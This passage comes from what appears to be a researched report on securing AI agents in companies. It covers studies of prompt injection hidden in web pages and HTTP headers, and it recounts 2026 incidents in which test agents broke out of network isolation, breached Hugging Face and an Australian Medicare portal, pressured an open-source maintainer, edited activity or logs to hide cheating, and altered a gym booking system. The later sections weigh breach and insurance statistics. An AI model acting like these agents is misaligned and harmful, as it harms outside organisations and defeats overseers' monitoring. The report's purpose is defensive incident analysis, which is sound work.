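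This ratio is not a reliable estimate of how common injections are. trackr.live's *Half the Validated Prompt Injections Rode in HTTP Headers* (2026) explains that the researchers combined a general collection of web pages with one already filtered for signs of injection. They did not publish separate results for the two collections. The filtering would make the ratio too high for the web as a whole, but the search also missed some injections, and the researchers call their count a lower bound.

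About 51% of the injections were in HTTP headers, information that a web server sends with a page but a browser does not display. The researchers accepted all matches in headers as genuine without reviewing each one, so about half of the total depends on the assumption that such text rarely appears there by accident. An injection in a header can affect an agent only if the application passes headers to the model. If it does, a scanner that checks only the page's text will miss the injection.

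People would rarely notice these instructions, because only 236 (1.5%) were plainly visible on the page. Another 1,583 had disappeared before the researchers could check whether they were visible.

The one-in-78,000 figure is rough, but at that rate only about one in 800 alerts from the scanner in the earlier false-alarm example would be genuine, so scanning the web could be difficult.

Google's researchers ran a similar search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the search covered two to three billion pages per month, including blogs and forums but not social media. The researchers looked for known patterns of injection and then used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches, according to SecurityWeek. This method is likely to miss attacks with unfamiliar wording, which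 are also the most likely to get past a scanner.

Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It is hard to judge the size of the danger from a percentage increase without the starting number. Most of the people who wrote the injections seemed to be playing pranks or running experiments. Some pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's computer, but Google thought these simple instructions were unlikely to work. The researchers did not find the advanced techniques described in recent papers.

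Finding an injection on a page does not show that any agent read it, let alone followed it. To establish that, someone would have to connect the page to an agent's logs, which outside researchers can rarely access.

Criminals appear to be getting more serious about indirect prompt injection. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that they are developing tools to attack agents this way. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that in October the security company Forever Security described an instruction file in a computer's Downloads folder that tried to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. A search of public web pages could not find that file in the folder or a malicious invoice in a company's mailbox.

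## Agents that exceeded their instructions, and what monitoring caught

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, each reported agents that had acted against outside organisations without permission. The agents were trying to finish tasks their testers had set, and no attacker was directing them. Laboratory tests are a poor guide to how often a company's agents will misbehave, but these cases are good evidence about monitoring because the reports give dates for when the agents acted, when someone noticed and when someone stopped them.

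### What a company can record

A company can record an agent's work in five places. The last column gives possible warning signs for the accounts assistant.

| Place | What the record contains | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Text entering and leaving the model, including any written reasoning | Reasoning about how to get round the payment limit |
| Harness (the software that runs the model and its tools) | Tool calls, their inputs and results, and refusals | Ten refused payments in a row |
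| Host (the machine the agent runs on) | Programs started, files changed, new user accounts | A program that invoice work doesn't need |
| Network | Addresses contacted and amounts of data sent | A large upload to an unfamiliar address |
| Identity system | Keys and accounts used, and the systems they opened | The assistant's key opening the payroll system |

A reviewer who reads only one of these records can be misled. In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), agents reasoned that the systems they were attacking were part of a simulation. A reviewer could have seen from the network logs that this was wrong, because the traffic was going to the public internet.

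Agents may also alter records they can access. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes models that cheated on tests and then tried to erase or change their message logs to hide this from the software grading their answers. None of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs its monitors read. A company can get similar protection by following the official advice to keep agents from writing to logs, for example by storing the logs on a separate system.

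Logs kept by the systems an agent uses are also valuable. In TechRadar, the co-founder of the security company Mitiga advises companies to treat an agent's account of its work as a claim and check it against those logs. The payment system, for example, can record every draft it accepts, whatever the assistant reports.

Complete logs are a safeguard, but they can also expose sensitive data. The accounts assistant's logs would contain suppliers' bank details and any personal data in the emails, so the company would have to protect them too. National Law Review advises companies to work out, before an incident, how keeping records of an agent's reasoning and refused tool calls fits with their privacy duties. There is also no agreed method for monitoring AI systems in use. After three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) reported repeated calls for more guidance.

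### Logging, alerting and stopping

Logging records what an agent did. Alerting identifies suspicious events and reports them to a person or a program. Stopping the agent requires a technical means, such as revoking its key to a payment tool, and someone with the authority to use it. A company can have excellent logs without having alerts or the ability to stop an agent.

Japan AISI, the Japanese counterpart of the British institute, warns that a company that can't tell how far an AI incident has spread may shut down far more than necessary. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to security incidents, advises companies to prepare by listing every account and key an AI system uses. He also advises them to decide beforehand what they can isolate without interrupting their business and how much harm doing nothing would cause.

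The decision is fairly easy for the accounts assistant. If the department handles 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, an hour's pause delays about 25 drafts, so software could suspend the payment tool after any suspicious event and leave the clerk to restart it. Stopping an agent that serves customers in a busy online shop would be more disruptive, so its owner might want stronger evidence first, or a way to disable one tool at a time.

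### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and using security flaws. The agents ran without the filters that OpenAI adds to its products. They had no direct internet access, but their isolation depended on a shared internal server that supplied software packages, and they compromised that server to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they expected to find solutions to the exercises.

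OpenAI had received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the package server as a message board, and also saw forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. The package server failed on 4 July, and the next day responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July.

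Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alert flagged unusual use of identities connected with the package server. A day later, investigators found that the agents had collected the same credentials that Hugging Face had reported stolen and already replaced.

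This alert came eight days after the break-in began. The alert of 27 June had come two weeks earlier, and responders had correctly identified the test behind it. Better detection would have made little difference that day, because staff already knew which test to stop but had no rule requiring them to stop it.

OpenAI has since adopted a deadline for responding to severe alerts. If the staff who receive one can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software that would end a test if nobody responds. Such short deadlines are reasonable because the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A team that reviewed alerts once a day could have missed the entire escalation.

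OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the system after studying this incident, so the claim is weak evidence that the system would catch a different incident.

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July. The account of those alerts therefore comes from OpenAI, although it reflects poorly on the company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from it that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

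### Records that nobody had read

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six affected the same organisation. Claude's task in every case was to break into a simulated system and retrieve hidden information, so the rate can't be applied to an assistant that processes invoices.

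Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. The network isolation had failed, and neither company had checked it properly. In the most serious incident, the agent obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

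The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence of them had been available for about three months when Anthropic began its review on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

One outside control did work in the second incident. An agent published a malicious package on PyPI, and the registry's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 systems, including a security company's malware scanner.

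The models reacted differently to signs that a target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the target was real and continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 suspected it but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic says the newest model's behaviour may be a sign of progress but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. A company can't rely on a model's own judgement to stop an agent.

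On 18 June, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website, and the breach went unnoticed for 54 days. The agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test when a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, blocked some of its requests. The agent got around the restrictions and, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was outdated and that OpenAI found no sign of access to patient records. The non-public material included aggregate statistics and internal file names.

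OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face incident. It notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents* reports that OpenAI said it spent the time in between "validating and investigating the facts". The government had not detected the breach on its own. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says an investigation will examine why.

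Delays like these can last until the evidence has been deleted. Mitiga's co-founder says companies typically keep logs for 90 days. Under that policy, the portal's logs from 18 June would have been six days from deletion when OpenAI's email arrived, and one day from deletion when Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate on 15 September. Keeping logs for a year would take more storage but would cover every delay described here.

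### A stop within an hour

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

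Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Neither percentage is a general rate of misbehaviour. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had ended every run within an hour of the alert. This was much faster than in the other cases, but by then agents had been taking unsanctioned actions for up to three days. The alert also depended on one conspicuous kind of traffic, so it doesn't show that general monitoring would catch less obvious behaviour. AISI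 is adding monitoring that runs during each test and can block actions.

None of the agents tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. They did not need to, since AISI had given them the internet access they used. A sandbox that protects a company's own systems may not protect outsiders unless it also limits where the agent can connect.

### An ordinary gym booking

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) covers a notice the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) issued in August, after press reports about an AI assistant in Australia that was booking gym classes for a user. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

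In the notice, the directorate repeats its advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks and have a person approve their actions. Limiting the agent to low-risk tasks would hardly have helped, because booking a gym class is already one. Approval might have helped if the user had seen the proposed change to the waiting list. The most reliable remedy was for the gym to make its booking system prevent customers from changing each other's places, whether or not they used an agent.

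The table compares the five cases. Delays run from the first known unauthorised access or action against an outside party.

| Case | Access the agent had | Control that failed | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Internal package server; no direct internet | Network isolation | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Nine days until OpenAI made the connection |
| Anthropic's tests | Open internet, by mistake | Network isolation | Anthropic, in a later review | About three months for the earliest |
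| Medicare portal | Public websites | The portal's access restrictions | OpenAI, in a later review | 54 days to discovery, 84 to notification |
| AISI's tests | Open internet, by choice | None limited the agents' use of the internet | AISI's security team | Up to three days |
| Gym booking | Gym's booking system | The system's limits on changes | Not reported | Not reported |

### How far the incidents carry over to companies

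Several features of the laboratory tests made trouble more likely than in a normal office. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), from the professional body for chartered accountants, notes that AISI used configurations that are not on sale and allowed internet access that a company should restrict. OpenAI later tried ExploitGym with the standard system prompt and surrounding software of its coding product, Codex. In preliminary experiments, this setup could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI also found that an optional review step, in which a second model checks risky tool calls, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

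OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, and part of the improvement came from written instructions, which the NCSC advises companies not to rely on alone. Still, a reduction that large suggests that an agent with its normal safeguards is much less likely to behave like the agents in the July incident.

Companies are also at a disadvantage compared with the laboratories, because they give their agents access to real systems and credentials from the first day, whereas the test agents had to find their own way to both. The accounts assistant, for example, already has access to the payment system. The Medicare and gym cases also began with routine errands rather than exercises in breaking into computers.

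In most of these cases, the agent had run into an obstacle. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises were unsolved by any model. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on their message board. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the agent had trouble reaching its simulated target and went looking elsewhere. The Medicare portal had refused the agent's requests. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

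In response to this pattern, a company can give the agent an acceptable way to fail, such as returning to the clerk any invoice that lacks a purchase order. It can also monitor refused tool calls. One refusal means a control worked, but a long series may mean the agent is looking for a way around it.

Nobody can yet calculate how often agents in ordinary companies exceed their instructions. After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two reports in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Mitiga's co-founder has since counted roughly 30 cases that four laboratories disclosed between July and October, and by his own tally the true number is more than 80. Such counts depend on what laboratories choose to publish. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a German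 wiki until Reuters revealed the incident.

### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target, a control incident has the AI system as the source of the harm and may have no outside victim. The agents' takeover of OpenAI's package server seems to qualify, even though it happened before the Hugging Face break-in. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

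National Law Review summarises the practices. Before starting a test, an organisation should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in its configuration, have a fast way to stop them, and have its leaders accept the remaining risk. During the test, it should monitor the model, harness, host and network, and keep agents away from the monitoring software and logs. It should also set "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has gone where it should not. For example, a company could leave a fake password in a folder the accounts assistant never needs, and raise an alert if anyone tries to use it. The agencies add that a model's output may contain attacks on the monitors.

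When something goes wrong, software should automatically shut down the affected run and pause similar agents. Staff should revoke any credentials the agent reached and preserve the evidence, including refused tool calls. They should also confirm the key facts themselves, using models from a different family as a cross-check. Before restarting, they should verify that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. OpenAI's experience in early July supports this check. The company blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing, and agents reached the internet again within about a day.

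The definition of a control incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor, because the agencies count actions directed by an adversary as instructed. It therefore excludes a case where a hidden instruction in an email makes the accounts assistant draft a payment to a criminal, but it may cover a case where the assistant changes due dates to meet its manager's deadline.

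This distinction is useful to a laboratory checking whether its training produced the behaviour, but less useful to a company in the first hour of an incident. Nobody knows at that stage whether the agent was following an attacker's text, and the company has to suspend the tool and save the logs in either case. The distinction is also harder to draw when agents influence one another. OpenAI says that messages from other agents led some of its models away from their assigned goals, and it is unclear whether the author of such a message would count as an adversary.

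### What deployers and victims need

Mitiga's co-founder praises the agencies for applying incident response to a new kind of failure, but argues that they wrote mainly for a handful of laboratories, whose models tens of thousands of companies use. By his count, about half of the incidents reached an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent at the time. He also objects that the agencies exclude prompt injection and leave identity records out of the four layers they say to monitor. A deployed agent acts through accounts, access tokens and keys, and the systems that accept these credentials keep records that the agent does not write.

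The July incident supports his view on identity records, because unusual use of identities triggered the alert that finally led OpenAI to its agents. The Salesloft Drift thefts, in which attackers used valid tokens, also suggest that these records deserve attention. They may be the best evidence available to a company that uses a hosted assistant, since the supplier holds the records of the model and harness. His company sells security services, but most businesses already have some identity records and can begin by reading them.

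His criticism about victims is only partly fair. The practices call for organisations to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were not its final target, and to share timelines and transcripts with them. The agencies also say the practices may apply to companies that deploy highly capable agents, and NIST plans to cover agentic systems in later work. But a laboratory can revoke only the credentials it controls, so a victim has to cancel its own tokens and search its own systems for anything the agent left behind, such as new accounts or published packages.

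To do that, the victim has to receive the warning. OpenAI sent its notice about the Medicare portal to a public mailbox that researchers normally use to report security flaws, and five days passed before Services Australia alerted the Australian Signals Directorate. Mitiga's co-founder advises companies to write notification terms into their contracts with agent suppliers and to make sure laboratories can find the right contact. A company that has no dealings with the laboratory can't rely on a contract, but it can have someone read its security mailbox every day at little cost.

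## Surveys, breach statistics and insurance data on security controls

The best test of a security checklist is whether companies that follow it lose less than similar companies that don't. Case reports can't provide that comparison, because they cover only companies where something went wrong. The best-known statistics on AI security have the same limitation.

### The 97% figure

In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, 13% of organisations reported a breach involving their AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper AI access controls. These figures alone do not show that access controls would have prevented most of these breaches.

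The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, conducted the study, and IBM sponsored and analysed it. The researchers interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations, all of which had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. The 13% is therefore a share of breached organisations, about 78 of the 600. About 76 of those 78 lacked the controls. A further 8% of the 600 did not know whether their breach had involved AI.

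The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) reports that 21% of these organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application. Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls, such as role-based access (permissions that depend on a person's job) and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password).

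Neither percentage can show whether the controls work. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 companies that use AI, 100 suffer an AI breach in a year, and 97 of those 100 lacked access controls, the same proportion as in IBM's 2025 report. The table shows three possibilities for the other 9,900 companies. The risk ratio is the risk of a breach without the controls divided by the risk with them.

| Companies without the controls | Breached, without controls | Breached, with controls | Risk ratio |
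|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 97 of 5,000 (1.94%) | 3 of 5,000 (0.06%) | 32 |
| 9,700 (97%) | 97 of 9,700 (1%) | 3 of 300 (1%) | 1 |
| 9,900 (99%) | 97 of 9,900 (0.98%) | 3 of 100 (3%) | 0.33 |

If half of all companies lacked the controls, those without them were 32 times as likely to have a breach. If 97% lacked them, the controls made no difference, and if 99% did, companies with the controls fared worse. With p as the share of breached companies that lacked the controls, and q as the share of all comparable companies that lacked them, the formula is:

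risk ratio = p(1 − q) / (q(1 − p))

IBM's reports give p. To find q, researchers would have to ask the same question of similar companies that use AI, including those that had no breach.

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) has one figure that comes closer to q. Only 40% of organisations in the study used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. If p is 92% and q is 60%, the risk ratio is nearly 8.

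The comparison is not strong evidence for access controls, because the study included only organisations that had suffered a breach of some kind and so excluded any whose controls kept attackers out altogether. The two questions also seem to differ, since one concerns using any access controls and the other lacking proper ones. People whose company has just lost data through an AI system may well decide that its controls were not proper, which would make controls look more useful than they are. But some organisations without controls may have had no AI systems to attack, which would have the opposite effect. Nobody can correct for these errors from the published figures.

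IBM acknowledges that its sampling was not scientific, so margins of error don't apply, and that the sample probably over-represents organisations with mature security programmes. Regional results depend on even fewer organisations. IBM (2026) included only 34 in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, so each one accounts for about three percentage points of that region's results.

### What breached companies had in place

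IBM's study also covered some of the practices that official guidance recommends. Emerging Europe reports that 46% of organisations in the 2026 study secured the identities of machines and agents in their AI workflows. The table compares other 2026 answers with those from 2025.

| Practice | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI governance policy | 37% | 32% |
| Strict approval of AI deployments | 45% | 38% |
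| AI governance technology | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |

In the 2025 report, IBM calculated the figures below the first row only among organisations that had a finished policy, so the 34% that ran regular audits were about 13% of the whole sample. Emerging Europe treats the 2026 figures as shares of all organisations, but if IBM calculated them the same way as in 2025, adoption across all organisations was much lower.

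IBM studies different organisations each year, so the declines between the two years do not show that companies abandoned these practices. All the organisations had suffered a breach, so the figures are not adoption rates for companies in general. The audit for unapproved tools is the closest measure here to an AI inventory, but a company could pass one without listing the models and libraries inside its approved tools.

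In 2025, 30% of the organisations with an AI incident said attackers reached their AI systems through a supply-chain compromise, such as a tampered plug-in, and 17% said through prompt injection. In 2026, IBM found that the two most common causes were compromised applications, plug-ins or programming interfaces, and badly configured cloud services, at 27% each. Companies do report prompt injection, then, although it was absent from the five attacks with victims described earlier. But the 17% in 2025 was only about 13 organisations. If the share was similar in 2026, IBM's average cost of $5.89 million for prompt injection is based on about 21 organisations.

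### Employees' use of AI

Verizon, a telecoms company that also sells security services, bases its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* mainly on incident records instead of interviews. The report combines data on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurance brokers. Verizon gives the period as November 2024 to October 2025. It counts a breach only when someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party, whereas IBM also includes data "potentially put at risk", so their percentages are not directly comparable.

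The report's main findings on AI inside companies concern employees. Verizon classes 45% of them as regular users of AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier. Its press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes this group as using unapproved AI, but the report's summary defines it as using AI "authorized or not". The share using unapproved tools may therefore be much smaller.

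On company devices, 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts. A company can't set the permissions on an employee's personal account or read its logs. Even if it secures its official AI assistant, it can still lose data when a clerk pastes a contract into a chatbot through a personal account.

Verizon also analysed alerts from data loss prevention software, which watches for sensitive data leaving a company. Use of unapproved AI was the third most common action by insiders who meant no harm, and its share had quadrupled in a year. Source code was the most common type of data sent. The records cover only companies that own such software, and they don't show how often the data later reached a criminal.

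Checklist publishers use breach statistics to support their advice. The Center for Internet Security publishes a set of security controls and contributes data to Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR). In *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), it argues that the report "reinforces the power" of those controls. Verizon found that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting software vulnerabilities, so fixing vulnerabilities belongs on a checklist. But showing that the checklist works would require comparing companies that followed it with companies that didn't.

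### Studies of ordinary security controls

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies of general cyber security that linked controls at real organisations to outcomes such as insurance claims, ransomware and infected computers. Eleven of the studies came from industry and seven from universities.

The strongest results concerned a company's attack surface, the parts of its systems that an attacker could reach. The insurance broker Marsh found that organisations using hardening techniques, such as switching off unneeded services, were 5.58 times less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. Installing security updates promptly came second. The insurer Coalition found that customers running software that its supplier no longer updated were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim, and that those with a single unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more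 likely to do so.

Part of a company's risk comes from its size. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of internet addresses and domains they managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks. Dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A comparison that ignores size could therefore make a small company with few controls look better protected than a large one with many.

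Microsoft found that multi-factor authentication cut the risk of account compromise by 99%, but in Marsh's data it had the weakest association with claims of the 11 controls tested. Woods and Seymour suggest that companies may apply it inconsistently. An attacker needs only one unprotected account, so covering 95% of accounts doesn't provide 95% of the benefit. Marsh's clients may also face more capable attackers. The review concludes that how well a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control.

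Woods and Seymour both hold positions at Coalition, one of the insurers whose data they reviewed. Most of the industry studies also come from companies that sell insurance or security products, and were not peer reviewed. However, an IT team can mostly carry out the two best-supported practices itself, using public advisories, so the evidence does not particularly favour buying from the companies that produced it.

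### Careful companies and ticked boxes

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme of basic security controls, which companies must adopt to win certain public contracts. Woods and Seymour discuss a 2019 study of the scheme, in which researchers invented four companies and drew 200 vulnerabilities at random from a list of 10,000 real ones. The scheme's controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of the 137 vulnerabilities that could have affected the companies.

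The 98.5% figure is not the share of attacks the scheme stops. The researchers assumed that companies install updates promptly, which many don't. Attackers also use only about 5% of known vulnerabilities, choosing those that give them the best return.

Insurance claims come from real companies and often from real attacks, so they avoid this problem. But a simple comparison of claims from certified and uncertified companies could still mislead because careful companies are more likely both to seek certification and to take precautions that no certificate covers (confounding). In the invented example below, careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim and the others have a 5% chance, whether or not they are certified.

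| | Certified companies | Their claims | Uncertified companies | Their claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 800 | 8 | 200 | 2 |
| Others | 200 | 10 | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 18 | 1,000 | 42 |

Certified companies make 57% fewer claims than uncertified ones, although the certificate does nothing to reduce claims. The difference disappears when the companies being compared are equally careful. In practice, insurers can compare companies of similar size in the same industry, but they can't measure carefulness directly.

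Confounding can also hide a benefit. Financial companies suffer many attacks despite having strong controls, because criminals target them more often. If an insurer compared banks with small shops, it might wrongly conclude that the controls were useless.

The published data contain signs of confounding. Woods and Seymour cite a study in which 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. A second login step doesn't help a company restore its files, so the companies that used one probably paid less often because they also had better recovery plans.

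IBM's cost figures raise similar doubts. In 2025, IBM listed 21 practices and products that were each associated with breach costs about $111,000 to $227,000 lower. These differences add up to nearly $3.8 million, or 85% of the $4.44 million average cost of a breach. A company can't expect to save that much by adopting the whole list, because companies with one of the practices probably had many of the others. Quantum security tools, for example, were associated with a reduction of about $197,000. If these tools protect against future quantum computers, as the name suggests, they are unlikely to have reduced the cost of today's breaches. More likely, the companies that buy them have large security budgets.

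The same doubt applies to the AI items on the list. Organisations with AI governance policies had breaches that cost about $147,000 less, but the policies themselves may account for little of the difference. IBM sells security and governance software, so it benefits if readers treat these differences as savings.

Self-reported compliance causes a separate error. A company may tick "yes" for multi-factor authentication when only its administrators use it, and an applicant for insurance has a reason to give the answer that lowers the premium. Suppose a control halves the yearly risk of a claim from 4% to 2%, but 40% of the companies that say they have it don't. The "yes" group has a risk of 2.8%, so the control appears to cut the risk by 30% instead of 50%. Some studies avoid questionnaires by scanning companies' systems from the internet. These scans can detect an out-of-date mail server,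 but not whether an accounts assistant has permission to edit suppliers' bank details.

An insurer could avoid both problems by offering free help with one control to a random half of its customers, then comparing claims from the two halves. Random assignment would spread careful companies about evenly between them.

### What insurance claims reveal about losses

Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) is more useful for estimating losses than for judging controls. CyberAcuView, which insurers founded to pool their data, supplied the study with 69,683 US cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. Insurers had recorded losses on 38,181 of them.

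Half of the paid claims involved losses of more than about $83,000, and a tenth involved more than $920,000. IBM's global average of $4.99 million is about 60 times Verizon's median, partly because a few enormous losses raise an average far above what most companies lose. Verizon says the average of its own claims would also run to seven figures. IBM also leaves out very small breaches, which raises its average. Verizon's figures understate total losses because they exclude uninsured costs such as damage to a company's reputation.

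The loss figure a company uses can change its decision about buying security. Verizon reported a median loss of about $38,000 for companies with revenue under $25 million. If such a company bought a scanner for $20,000 a year that cut its yearly chance of a loss from 4% to 2%, the scanner would prevent an average of $760 in losses a year at $38,000 per loss. It would break even only if the average loss were $1 million, about where the worst 2.5% of claims from companies this size begin. Removing the assistant's permission to edit bank details might take an employee an hour, so it could be worthwhile even if it prevented very few losses.

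Software supply-chain incidents, which include malware and faulty updates that cause outages, made up only 2% of claims. But their median loss was about $253,000, three times the overall median, and the worst 2.5% of losses exceeded $100 million. A company that depends on one AI supplier should consider this kind of loss even if it is unlikely.

Claims could also show which AI controls reduce losses, if insurers record the necessary details. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) defines frequency as the number of claims per policy and severity as the average cost per claim. To calculate either for AI, an insurer would need to know which customers use agents, which controls they had before an incident, and whether an agent was involved in each claim. A record of ordinary payment fraud would not show an agent's involvement.

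### Which findings carry over to AI

The studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed measured ordinary computer systems, mostly before companies used AI agents. Their results apply best to AI systems that fail in the same way as other software. The table gives six of Marsh's results. A figure of 2 means that organisations with the control were about half as likely to make a claim as those without it, though Marsh did not adjust for other differences between the two groups.

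| Ordinary control | Marsh's figure | Nearest equivalent for an agent | How well the finding carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | Removing unneeded tools and network access | Well: an attacker has less to reach or misuse |
| Managing privileged accounts | 2.92 | Narrow, short-lived credentials | Well for stolen credentials; less well when an agent misuses valid ones |
| Monitoring of computers | 2.23 | Monitoring of tool calls and of the agent's machine | Partly: agents can act faster than staff respond |
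| Staff training | 1.76 | Training for the clerk who approves payments | Only to people: it does not change how the model treats an email |
| Email filtering | 1.56 | Prompt-injection scanner | Poorly: filters for ordinary email look for different signs |
| Multi-factor authentication | 1.44 | None for the agent's own decisions | Poorly: it protects the clerk's login, but the agent is already logged in |

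Other kinds of evidence strengthen the case for hardening and narrow credentials. In experiments, limiting agents' actions reduced successful attacks, and in IBM's 2026 study the most common AI incidents involved connected software and cloud settings. An exposed database makes an AI application vulnerable just as it would any other application.

Installing security updates quickly should help protect agents too, because they run on ordinary libraries and servers. Verizon reports that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on a US government list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and took a median of 43 days. Updates are still useful against AI-assisted attackers, since fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware observations in Verizon's report involved techniques with at most one known earlier example. Some of the report's data on attackers came from Anthropic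 (2026), which studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, so attackers who avoided detection or used other companies' models may behave differently.

A company can wait a day before accepting new releases and still fix serious vulnerabilities within seven days. Waiting a day kept out most of the malicious packages in Santos-Grueiro's study, and Marsh found fewer claims among organisations that fixed serious vulnerabilities within seven days.

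Updates can't remove every weakness in an AI system. A newer model may still follow some injected instructions, and updating the software around a model doesn't remove any backdoor in its weights.

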